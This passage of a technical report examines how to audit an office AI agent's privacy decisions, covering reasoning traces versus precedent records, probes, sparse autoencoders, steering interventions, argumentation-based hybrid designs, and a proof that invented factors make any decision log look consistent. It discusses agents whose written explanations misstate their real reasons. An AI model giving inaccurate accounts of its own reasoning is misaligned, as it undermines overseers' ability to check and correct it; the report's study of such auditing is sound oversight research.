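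This reply is convincing when the purpose is to raise an alarm. A trace containing "I will paste the medical record into the shared document" deserves attention even if it omits half of the agent's reasons. The reply is less convincing when someone wants to contest a decision, because an omitted reason may have determined the outcome. Auditors can still use an incomplete trace to identify what to test, including considerations missing from the list of factors.

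### A trace and a case record of the same decision

Suppose the office agent's trace for c3 reads: "Someone has threatened her, so this is urgent. She gave the address in confidence, and I can't confirm who is writing. If this is the person who threatened her, answering could get her hurt. I won't share it." The case base records this decision with the factors d1, w1 and w2, the outcome "withhold" and the reason w2.

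| | Trace | Case record |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment in later cases | None, unless a reader infers a general reason | Withhold whenever w2 is present and d1 is the only factor for disclosure |
| What it leaves out | Unwritten influences and any comparison with earlier decisions | The degree of danger and doubt, the fear of an impostor, and other options |
| How to show it is wrong | Change a fact it names, or edit the text, and see whether the decision changes | Find a situation where it requires withholding but the agent discloses |

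The record predicts what the agent will do in later cases. If the same unverified sender also asks for health information, the factors are {d1, w1, w2, w3}, and the agent must still withhold. If it discloses in 19 of 20 runs, either the record is wrong about the agent or the coding is wrong. The trace can't be tested this way, because the agent could disclose next time and write that urgency outweighed its doubts. The two traces would not contradict each other until someone extracted a priority from each, and doing that is already building a case base.

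However, the fear of an impostor in the trace applies to a threat but hardly to a medical emergency. The record lacks this distinction because both count as d1. If the agent sends the address when the unverified sender asks for an ambulance, the trace was a better guide to its behavior than the record, and the auditor should split d1 into two factors.

The recorded reason is only as reliable as the evidence for it. If the auditor copied w2 from the trace, any error in the trace carries into the case base, where it looks more authoritative. The auditor can check the reason by running the situation twice, removing a different objection each time. If the agent discloses in {d1, w1} and withholds in {d1, w2}, then the doubt about the sender (w2) was enough for refusal and the confidence (w1) was not. This result supports the recorded reason whatever the agent wrote. It does not prove that the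 agent compared the two considerations in the way the record suggests. Proving that requires tests on decisions that were not used to build the case base.

The two accounts will sometimes conflict. For example, the agent might refuse in {d1, w2, w3} and write only that health information is private. If it still refuses when the request no longer concerns health, but discloses once it can verify the sender, the auditor should record w2 as the reason and report that the agent's explanation was wrong.

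## Looking for factors and priorities inside the model

An auditor who can run the agent's model directly can also examine the numbers it computes while reading a request. These numbers may help determine whether an agent that leaked a medical record had represented the record as sensitive, a question that behaviour and reasoning traces leave open.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

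A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which researchers treat as a vector h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b.

To build a probe for w2, an auditor would label some requests as having or lacking an unverified sender, record the activations, and choose w and b so that requests with an unverified sender score higher. The language model stays unchanged. If the probe also sorts new requests correctly, the activations contain information about w2, or about something that usually accompanies it.

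The usual measure of success is the AUC, also written AUROC. It is the probability that a random passage with the factor scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance performance and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on how common the factor is, so a probe with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when the factor is rare. With an AUC of 0.99, a probe might catch 95% of unverified senders and wrongly flag 5% of other requests. If 20 requests in 1,000 are unverified, the probe would raise 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

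A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction called a feature, and f is its strength. At any one token, nearly all features have a strength of zero. People can read the passages where a feature is strong and work out what it seems to represent.

### Finding CATO's factors

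Zhang and Ashley looked for all 26 CATO factors in three small open models, using 6,992 short generated passages that contained a factor and 901 that did not. They trained on about half of the passages and tested on the rest. For every factor in every model, a probe on the full activations reached an AUC of 0.998 to 1.000 at the best of three layers. Much of the information was also available from a few sparse autoencoder features. These are the average AUCs at the middle layer:

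| Features used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen at random | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| The best one | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| The best five | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

However, word counts alone separate these passages almost perfectly, so the result does not show that the models represent the legal idea separately from its wording. A probe for w2 might likewise detect only phrases such as "cannot confirm". Zhang and Ashley suggest testing passages in which the legal facts change but the wording stays nearly the same. For the office agent, an auditor could compare "IT confirmed that the head of security sent this" with "the head of security confirmed that IT sent this". Both sentences use the same words, but only in the first does IT verify a request made in the head of security's name.

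In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran a test of this kind on a large commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived directions for emotions from stories about them, then compared two messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted more. The messages differed only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 mg. In later layers, the direction for "terrified" was more active at 8,000 mg, a dangerous dose. Word choice can hardly explain this difference, so the activations must reflect what the number meant in context.

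One feature can also correspond to two factors that a lawyer would keep apart. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single feature for both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it". An auditor who relied on such a feature could confuse, for example, whether an employee could have consented with whether she did.

Zhang and Ashley tested whether the features chosen in Qwen3-8B depended on the training passages. They resampled the passages three times, chose five features per factor each time, and required an average overlap of at least 0.6, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. Two sets of five reach 0.6 only if they share at least four features. The features for 22 of the 26 factors met this threshold. For each of the other four, ten rounds of resampling selected only eight or nine different features in total,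 and the predictions stayed accurate.

This check used only one autoencoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that some features change when researchers retrain the autoencoder, and that these unstable features track capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words more often than stable ones do. An audit finding that relies on a numbered feature is therefore weak unless a similar feature appears in a second autoencoder.

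### Reading a conflict between values

Finding factors inside a model shows at most which ones it represented, not how it resolved a conflict. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) tried to identify how the model resolved it. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other, such as privacy and autonomy. Another model scored how well each response preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and they tried to predict the difference between the two scores.

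Their method gives each value i a loading λᵢ on a shared set of directions A. It reads a conflict between values i and j as

mᵢⱼ = (λᵢ − λⱼ) · Ah,

where a positive m predicts a response that favours i. In the simplest version, A is a single direction and each loading is one number. The loadings are not a ranking of values, though. They stay the same for every request, but Ah can be positive for one request and negative for another, so the same pair of loadings can predict privacy in one case and autonomy in the next.

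The method assigns loadings to individual values rather than pairs, so it can make predictions about a pair without labels for it. Che and Wu left out one pair at a time, computed its direction from the others, and predicted the outcomes from activations averaged over the whole response. The mean AUROC was 0.69 to 0.81 across five open models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. Predictions were better for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy than for conflicts between two protective values. For Qwen2.5-14B, the direction extrapolated from ten pairs to honesty against privacy pointed the wrong way in 88% of resamples. This matters for an office agent because safety against privacy is also a conflict between protective values.

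The method can also predict an outcome before the model has written anything, but this version needs labels for the pair in question. Che and Wu tested it on three pairs in three sizes of Qwen2.5 and compared it with a classifier that counted words and with a baseline that knew only which value the instructions put first:

| What the predictor sees | Activations | Word counts | Stated priority only |
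|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 0.79–0.88 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Request and full response | 0.87–0.92 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.69–0.72 |

Here the activations clearly contain information that word counts don't capture, at least before the response begins. But word counts are a crude measure of a request, and a strong language model given the same text might do as well as the probe. An early warning could still help a company stop a disclosure before the agent sends it.

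### Information that a model may not use

A probe can find information in a model's activations that doesn't affect its decision. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 400 messages about patients, 144 of which described a hazard. A probe distinguished hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%). Setting 20 hazard-related features to the levels typical of detected hazards changed no decisions.

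The gap between how well the probe and the replies identified hazards is probably smaller than it looks. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A probe that only told these two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The researchers also trained their autoencoder on just these 400 messages, so its features may have been poor. But adding a different direction at high strength corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards, so the probe's accuracy clearly did not translate into good control over the replies.

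The way researchers fit a probe can itself lead them to directions that the model does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that, for each independent direction in which the activations vary, the probe's weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose a direction barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001, and happens to have a covariance of 0.001 with the target. Without a penalty, it gets a weight of 10. A direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets only 0.5. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.45.

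Emneby and colleagues tested this on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. The probe without a penalty fitted the years best. They then replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, to see whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the second person's. The prediction error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement. A probe with a suitable penalty fitted the years less well but cut this error to 7.1. An auditor who picked the most accurate probe would have picked the wrong one here. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of such interventions.

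Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B. Only about 12% of the features with the most weight in the probe were also among those that most affected the model's "true" or "false" answers. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked highly only in the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

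### Changing the activations

A probe therefore can't support a claim about what influenced a decision without an intervention. The common method is steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations as it runs. Che and Wu steered Qwen2.5-7B at one layer, using directions computed without labels for the pair under test. The judge's score differed by an average of 42.8 points between steering one way and steering the other, on a scale from −100 to 100. The difference was 59.0 points with directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 with random directions. The shift went the intended way for all eight pairs.

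This is good evidence that the directions can influence how the model resolves a conflict. It is weaker evidence that they control particular values, because they often worked on conflicts other than the ones they came from. When Che and Wu applied each pair's direction to the other pairs, 86% of the combinations moved the score by more than 10 points. The directions may partly control something broader, such as general caution. Che and Wu say that identifying the model's own mechanism would take further causal tests.

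Random directions are also an easy comparison to beat. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction of interest, as Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out in *SteerCheck*. They tested a direction meant to reduce flattery in Qwen3-14B, and none of 320 random directions had as large an effect. When they built 320 directions from the same examples with the labels randomly swapped, four had a larger effect, so the original direction failed their preset standard. But those four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so this stricter comparison is hard to interpret too.

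Strong steering can also push activations far outside their normal range. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) argues that steering then tests whether researchers can control the model, not whether the model normally uses the feature. Adding a feature and removing it can also give different results. In a Llama model, adding one direction was nearly enough to make the model say it did not know something, but removing that direction barely reduced such replies.

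A better test replaces a model's activations with those it produces on a similar request. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, which had to divide 100 units of money with a stranger. The model gave away 49.1% when told to act as a generous person and 22.1% when told to act as a selfish one. Under the generous prompt, the researchers set 328 features to their values from the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when they changed a random set of the same size. A steering direction built from these and related features also changed behaviour in other money games, but hardly affected answers to three number puzzles. The researchers found the features using explicit instructions to be generous or selfish, so the features may reflect those instructions more than any weighing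 the model does without them.

### Testing the reason recorded for c3

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses steering to audit models. The auditor states in advance whether a decision should depend on a concept, varies the concept inside the model, and measures how steeply the decision changes. When a legal model judged mock defendants only by their speech, changing the dialect shifted its conviction rate by about 3 points, while steering along a direction for race gave a sensitivity of about 20. However, a race direction derived from different texts gave less than 5, and stating the defendant's race in the prompt shifted the conviction rate by about 15 points in the opposite direction. Given these discrepancies, an internal measurement should not override what the model does with real text.

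For c3, the auditor wants to know whether doubt about the sender (w2) made the agent withhold the address. The test could go as follows:

1. Write pairs of requests that differ in whether the sender is verified but use nearly the same words.
2. Train a probe on some pairs and test it on the others, alongside a classifier that counts words.
3. Run c3, but replace its activation along the probe's direction v with the value from a matching request whose sender is verified: h′ = h + (v · h_verified − v · h)v. See whether the agent now discloses.
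4. Make the opposite replacement in {d1, w1}, where the agent discloses, and see whether it now withholds.
5. Repeat the replacements with a direction for w1 and with unrelated directions, and check that the replies still make sense.

If the probe cannot find w2, either the agent missed it or the probe may be inadequate. If the probe finds w2 but the replacements don't change the decision, the auditor can report only that the information was present. If replacing w2 changes the decision and replacing w1 does not, the result supports w2 as the recorded reason.

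The record also ranks w2 above d1, and this ranking requires evidence that danger favoured disclosure in the same request. Because the agent already withholds in c3, removing the danger would not change its decision. The auditor would have to check whether removing it lowers the already low probability of disclosure. Even if it does, the result would fit both an agent that ranks reasons and one that adds up weights.

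An auditor can answer some of these questions with less work by using paired requests, which don't require access to the model's internals. Interventions are most useful when the auditor cannot change a factor in the text without changing something else, or needs to know whether the agent missed a consideration or noticed it but gave others more weight.

So far, the evidence on legal factors and composed value conflicts comes only from small open models reading short, artificial texts. Zhang and Ashley's largest model had 8 billion parameters, and Che and Wu tested steering on one model with 7 billion. Neither study examined an agent searching a mailbox over many steps. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with emotion directions changed which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, so interventions can work in a large commercial model. But they had access to the model's activations.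 A company renting a closed model normally doesn't, so it would need the developer to run the tests or give an outside auditor access.

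## Combining language models with formal argument

So far, this report has used the formal model to describe the agent's decisions from the outside. A company could instead build a formal model into the agent, so that it helps determine those decisions. Such systems are called hybrid designs, and they differ most in which part makes the decision.

| What decides | What the other part does | What people can inspect | What stays opaque |
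|---|---|---|---|
| The formal model | A language model turns text into factors or arguments | Every step from those inputs to the decision | How the language model chose the inputs |
| The language model | A formal model checks proposed actions against stated reasons | The limits on the agent, and whether an action respects them | The reading of the facts, and the choice among permitted actions |
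| The language model | A formal account explains the decision afterwards | A pattern in the decisions | How the agent reached them |

ARIEL, which uses a user's earlier decisions to answer privacy requests, belongs in the first row, and a precedent-based audit of an ordinary office agent belongs in the last. All of these designs still involve an opaque judgement, so a company choosing between them needs to know where it occurs in each.

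### Scoring arguments for and against

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, let a formal rule decide whether a claim is true. Their method, developed at Imperial College London, has three steps:

1. A language model writes an argument for the claim and one against it. It can then do the same for each of those arguments.
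2. The model gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is.
3. A fixed rule called DF-QuAD combines the scores into a final strength for the claim, which counts as true if the result is above 0.5.

DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of the supporters (s₁, s₂, …) and of the attackers (a₁, a₂, …):

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

A side with no arguments gets 0. If the claim has base score b, its final strength is

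b + (1 − b)(S − A) when S ≥ A, and b − b(A − S) when A > S.

In c1, the claim that the office agent should disclose the threatened employee's address might start with a neutral base score of 0.5. Suppose the model scores two supporting arguments, her danger at 0.7 and the requester's official role at 0.4, and one opposing argument, confidentiality, at 0.6. Then the combined support is S = 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82 and the opposition is A = 0.6. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.61, so the agent discloses the address.

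Anyone can check this calculation and see what would reverse the verdict. It would reverse if the argument from confidence scored above 0.82, or if the model wrote that argument twice in different words. Two attackers of 0.6 combine to 0.84, which lowers the final strength to 0.49. Freedman and colleagues allowed only one supporter and one attacker per argument, which prevents such repetition but also excludes a second genuine reason.

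The scores can also decide a case. In c3 the official role is absent and the sender is unverified. If the model scores that doubt at 0.5, the attacking arguments combine to 0.8 against 0.7 for danger, and the result is 0.45, so the agent withholds. If the model scores it at 0.2, the result is 0.51 and the agent discloses. The employee can see the 0.2 but not why the model assigned it.

With a neutral base score and a single layer of arguments, disclosure wins exactly when the sum of −ln(1 − s) over the supporters exceeds the sum of −ln(1 − a) over the attackers, where s and a are the scores of individual supporters and attackers. If each factor kept the same score in every request, DF-QuAD would amount to adding up weights and could not reproduce the four decisions that no set of weights fits. But the model scores the factors afresh for each request, and varying scores can produce almost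 any pattern of decisions. An auditor should check whether the same factor gets similar scores in similar requests.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a related method, states that the framework fixes only the range of the base scores and that an assessor has to supply the values. It also notes that the computed strengths are not calibrated probabilities, so a result of 0.61 does not mean that disclosure has a 61% chance of being right.

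### Accuracy with and without arguments

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 true or false claims. GPT-4o mini judged these shares correctly, using one layer of arguments:

| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 78% | 77% | 74% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 75% | 72% |
| The model's confidence in the claim | 79% | 74% | 71% |
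| Arguments, with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74% | 66% | 62% |
| Arguments, with the claim starting at the model's own estimate | 81% | 74% | 71% |

They conclude that their method performs about as well as step-by-step reasoning and also explains its verdicts. That holds only for the version in the last row, which starts from the model's own estimate of the claim. When the verdict depended on the arguments alone, accuracy was 4 to 12 percentage points lower than when the model was asked directly. The model's confidence was also almost as accurate without any arguments. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's own estimate, which the arguments don't explain.

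A comparison using a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is less favourable to the Imperial College method. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* used 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and similar disputes. With claims starting at 0.5, the method answered 65.7% correctly with one layer of arguments and 64.6% with two, while the model answered 74.4% correctly when asked directly.

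The same paper proposes a design that did better, at 78.4%. The language model generates arguments from the standpoint of each participant in the debate, and a separate model trained to choose between options supplies the starting score. That separate model alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the arguments added 1.4 points. They helped most when its confidence was low. When its confidence was 80% or more, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

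The evidence for the fixed rule itself is better. When DeepSeek made the final judgement from the same arguments, scores and starting estimate, it was right only 75.1% of the time, less often than the rule was on these tasks.

The design's other advantage is that objections have a predictable effect, which an ordinary chatbot does not guarantee. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument that favours the claim can never lower the claim's final strength, and raising the score of one that counts against it can never increase it. In their example, a user lowers the score of a badly reasoned attack from 0.9 to 0.5, and the verdict changes from false to true. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) provides a web page where users can change a score with a slider or add their own arguments. However, the proof covers only the direction of the change, so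 it does not prevent a manager who wants the address from setting the score for confidentiality to zero.

### Corrections that carry over to other cases

Correcting one verdict does not prevent the same mistake on the next request. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this problem with a system named ArgEval. A language model reads policy documents, lists the options and writes general arguments for and against each one. Every argument has a base score and a condition for when it applies. For a new case, the model extracts the relevant facts, a program removes the arguments whose conditions are not met, and DF-QuAD computes the result.

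In the office, one general argument might be "withhold, because the person gave the information in confidence", which applies whenever w1 is present. If the privacy staff raise this argument's score after a complaint, the change affects every later request that contains w1.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The 360 invented patients covered every combination of a few values for age, a genetic marker, everyday functioning, tumour location and sex. The correct answers came from rules that an oncologist advised on and reviewed. The best version of ArgEval, which used Qwen3-30B, matched these answers in 88.2% of cases, compared with 86.3% when the model answered directly. But the worst of the 16 versions matched only 44.3%. A flaw in ArgEval's general arguments affects every patient to whom they apply.

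The researchers then took a version that scored 80.1% and corrected its recommendations for one patient. They adjusted the scores of arguments about a radiotherapy dose. They also clarified two descriptions, because the language model had failed to recognise that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, ruled out surgery. The match across all patients rose to 87.8%, about the same as that version's model achieved when asked directly.

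This is encouraging, but the test suited the method. The patients differed in only five respects, and a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus, so one correction could repair many answers. The people making the corrections also knew the right answers. A mistaken correction could just as easily make many answers wrong, so the privacy staff should rerun a set of settled requests after every change.

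One repair corrected the argument scores that caused the radiotherapy mistake, and the other corrected the factor ascription that caused the surgery mistake. ArgEval lets people correct both kinds of error, but they first have to find out which kind they are dealing with.

### Cases that attack other cases

A designer can avoid scores altogether by using decided cases as the arguments. Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, which Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Francesca Toni introduced in 2016, records each case as a set of factors and an outcome. It also adds an empty case with a default outcome, such as "withhold". The standard version has three rules:

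- A case attacks another with the opposite outcome if it contains all the other's factors and at least one more. If a case with the attacker's outcome lies between the two, the attack comes from that closer case instead.
- The new request attacks every case that has a factor the request lacks, which removes that case as irrelevant.
- The default outcome applies if the empty case belongs to the grounded extension, the cautious choice of acceptable arguments. Otherwise the opposite outcome applies.

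A more specific case shows an exception to a more general one. Suppose a message in the name of the head of security asks for the threatened employee's address, but the agent cannot verify the message. The factors are {d1, d3, w1, w2}, and the default is to withhold. c2 is excluded because it concerned health, which is not at issue in this request. The disclosure in c1 attacks the empty case, and nothing attacks c1, so the agent must disclose. The refusal in c3 has no effect because c3 lacks d3 and so is not a more specific version of c1.

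If the default is to disclose, c3 attacks the empty case, nothing attacks c3, and the agent must withhold instead. Under the reason model, cases c1 to c3 leave this request open. The argumentation method always returns an answer, but here that answer is the opposite of whichever default somebody chose in advance.

Another weakness of the method for this purpose is that it ignores which side a factor favours, as Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*. Suppose the verified head of security asks for the same address, but the employee never gave it in confidence. The factors are {d1, d3}. Because c1 contains w1 and the request does not, the method removes c1 as irrelevant. The agent now withholds the address by default, even though disclosure has become easier to justify.

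Designers can change how the method compares cases. Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)*, describe a patient who exercises, eats well and has an infection. One earlier patient who exercised and ate well was in good health, and another with an infection was in poor health. With poor health as the default, the standard comparison classifies the new patient as in good health, and the infection does not affect the result. If infection and sleep take priority over exercise and diet, the result changes to poor health. But this simple ranking wrongly classifies a patient who exercises and sleeps well as in poor health, so Gould and colleagues develop a version that handles several ranked comparisons. Each ranking is still a judgement about what matters, but it is written down.

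### Earlier cases without listed factors

The standard method needs a list of factors for every earlier case. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues extend it to cases that exist only as text. They assign a language model to each earlier case and give it the new case's factors. The model checks whether those factors cover everything relevant in the earlier case. If they do, the model lists the ones the earlier case contains, and a program applies the argumentation rules. An owner of confidential case files could provide these answers without sharing the files.

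They tested this on invented credit card applications with up to ten factors. The correct answer was whatever the formal method would give with perfect factor lists, so the scores measure agreement with the method and not the quality of the lending decisions. These are GPT-4o's results when the default was to reject:

| Factors in the new application | All cases in one prompt | One prompt, with the procedure explained | Extended method |
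|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54% | 64% | 24% |
| 8 | 46% | 52% | 74% |
| 10 | 18% | 28% | 98% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning matters more as the number of factors grows, but a simpler explanation for much of the improvement is that the models tended to call too many earlier cases relevant. When the new application has all ten factors, every earlier case is relevant, so this bias does no harm. When it has six, only about 2^(6 − 10) = 6% of cases are relevant, and the bias adds many false precedents. The models also extracted the factors correctly for only about 80% of the relevant cases.

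The extended method did worst on cases that contain a few factors from a longer list, as most requests to an office agent do. Newer models may judge relevance better, but a company should measure this on its own requests. It would be safer to code the earlier cases once, check the coding by hand and leave the comparison to the program.

### Letting the language model choose precedents

Some designs use no factors. In an early one, *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), a program retrieved the 15 past cases whose text most resembled that of the new case. A language model then judged separately whether each was a precedent, and the outcomes of those it selected determined the decision.

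Chen and Zhang compared precedents with written rules, such as a community's guidelines. The tasks were to decide whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities and to rate how toxic posts seemed to two groups of people. With precedents, the language model matched the groups' judgements 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points more often in four of the five groups. In the fifth, a community where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gain of 10.6 points could have been due to chance. When people did the selecting, precedents helped by 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four groups.

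The gains are large, but the precedents were past judgements from the same community or group, while the guidelines described its standards only in general terms. The comparison suggests that examples contain information that rules omit, but it does not isolate the benefit of reasoning from precedent.

Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants to make their own decisions after reviewing the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made from rules. In the fifth group, where binding precedents had not helped, the free decisions were 20 points better. The researchers could not test free decisions with the language model because the precedents would not all fit in one prompt, but it would be useful to run that test now.

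With this design, a person can see which past decisions determined the outcome and object to any of them. But the model outputs only yes or no for each case, without giving the shared reason. The retrieval step can also miss the best precedent. The first-aid officer's request for a list of medicines shares few words with c1, where the agent disclosed an address, so a search by textual similarity may return other messages about medicines and never pass c1 to the model. The choice of precedents is the opaque step here, so an auditor should examine the selected, rejected and unretrieved cases.

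### Formal limits on an agent's choices

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that keeps the flexibility of a language model while making the agent follow reasons that people can read. A moral module determines which types of action are permissible. The agent chooses a specific action of a permissible type, and a guard blocks any other action.

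The moral module contains rules that connect a fact to a type of action, and priorities between some of them. Like the reason model, it draws on John Horty's work on reasons. Jahn and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to a park and intend to harm themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the first rule applies and the assistant does nothing.

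A human adviser reviewing the case objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above data protection, the only rule that had applied. The correction now governs later cases, so it is in effect a precedent. The important difference from c1 is that somebody with authority has endorsed it.

In the next message, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule requires a report, the rule about the patient's wishes forbids it, and neither rule has priority, so the module permits either action and the language model chooses. If the model decides to call for help, the guard can still check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

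In this example, a reader can see that reporting danger outranks protecting data, but not why the language model reported the danger or stayed silent when the rules allowed both. The rules leave unresolved exactly the kind of conflict that an audit of value tradeoffs is meant to examine. Something must also decide whether the harm was "foreseeable" and whether a given phone call counts as "reporting" it. These are judgements of factor ascription, and the formal rules would not detect a mistake in either.

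In c3, the module could forbid the office agent from sending the address to an unverified person but leave it free to telephone the head of security on a known number. This gives the design a practical advantage over a scored verdict, because a formula that returns only "disclose" or "withhold" would leave out this option. The company could also tell the module to pass unresolved conflicts to a person instead of to the language model.

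Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one for language models. Their paper illustrates the GRACE architecture but leaves its evaluation to later work, including how much the limits reduce an agent's usefulness and whether it can learn from real human advisers. Until those results exist, GRACE is best treated as a clear proposal.

### Formal results as advice or explanation

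A language model can also receive a formal result as advice. In a second design from *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, a model looks for contradictions between pieces of evidence. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. A program then computes which pieces to accept. The language model receives all the evidence, the credibility scores and the list of accepted pieces, and gives the final answer.

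On a set of questions with conflicting sources, this raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%. Giving the model the list of accepted items without the credibility scores lowered accuracy to 76.7%. The program accepted all the evidence in 73% to 94% of questions, depending on the collection, so its result could not help the model choose between pieces of evidence. When the advice does distinguish between them, an auditor can compare it with the answer, but agreement does not show that the model relied on the advice.

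A formal explanation written after the decision is even further from the process that produced it. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), for example, use case-based argumentation in this way to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) object that such explanations leave the model's reasoning a fixed black box. They propose having a language model generate the arguments and a formal solver decide which to accept, so that a person who changes an argument also changes the conclusion. If the office agent's account of c3 was written after the decision, an employee who deletes "unverified requester" from it won't change how the agent decides the next request.

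The objection is sound, but letting a solver decide also has drawbacks. Vasileiou and colleagues list as open questions whether people can easily find and correct mistakes in the arguments, and whether doing so takes longer than working alone. A company that installs a solver also replaces the decision-maker it was auditing. The old agent's log no longer describes the new one, so the auditor has to collect decisions again.

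An explanation written afterwards works for any agent that leaves a record, including one that runs on a closed model, and does not alter the agent's behaviour. This makes it the natural choice for auditing an agent already in use, provided the auditor tests whether the explanation is true of that agent. A company still designing its agent could use precedents to decide the requests they clearly settle and send the rest to a person, much as ARIEL does. With only c1 to c3 as precedents, people would at first have to decide most of the difficult requests.

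## Testing whether the formal account is true of the agent

A formal account can fit every decision in the office agent's log and still be wrong about how the agent decides. During the audit, someone has to choose which considerations count as factors, which factors a request contains, which one was the reason for the decision, and whether a surprising decision is an inconsistency or a sign that the list of factors is too short. An auditor who makes these choices knowing what the agent did can produce a consistent table of precedents for any agent, even one that decided each request by tossing a coin. An employee who checked that table and found no contradictions would therefore learn nothing about the agent.

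This is the strongest form of the charge of false legibility, and it applies even to an honest auditor. If the auditor looks for a missing consideration whenever two decisions clash, and stops looking once they no longer do, the resulting table is no better supported than a rigged one.

### A proof that any decisions can look consistent

Suppose the agent has made n decisions. Decision i concerned a request with factors Fᵢ and had the outcome sᵢ. After seeing the outcomes, the auditor invents a new factor gᵢ for each decision. It favours the outcome sᵢ, it is present in that request and no other, and the auditor names it as the reason. It might have a respectable label, such as "the request arrived during the quarterly review". Each case is now

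cᵢ = (Fᵢ ∪ {gᵢ}, {gᵢ}, sᵢ).

This case base is consistent under the reason model, whatever the outcomes were. To see why, suppose it were inconsistent:

1. Some case cᵢ would rank a set of reasons A above an opposing set B, and some case cⱼ would rank B above A.
2. A case ranks A above B only if A contains the case's reason. So gᵢ is in A.
3. The case cⱼ ranks B above A only if every factor in A was present in cⱼ. So gᵢ was present in cⱼ.
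4. But gᵢ is present only in cᵢ, and cᵢ and cⱼ are different cases because their outcomes are opposite. The supposition is therefore false.

The argument holds whatever the agent decided, even if it tossed a coin for each decision or gave opposite answers to two identical requests. It also holds under the result model, where the reason includes all the winning factors and so includes gᵢ. Consistency is therefore no evidence about the agent if the auditor could choose factors after seeing the outcomes.

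This is less surprising given Liu and colleagues' theorem that a consistent case base always fits some procedure in which extra support for an outcome never reverses it. Here the procedure amounts to a lookup table that finds the one factor identifying a request and returns the recorded answer.

An auditor can detect a lookup table by testing it on new requests. The case cᵢ forces a decision only when gᵢ is present, and no new request contains gᵢ, so the table's coverage of new requests is zero. Real auditors will invent less absurd factors, some of which recur by chance. They also need fewer, because one private factor removes every contradiction that involves its case.

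### Explaining classifiers by precedent

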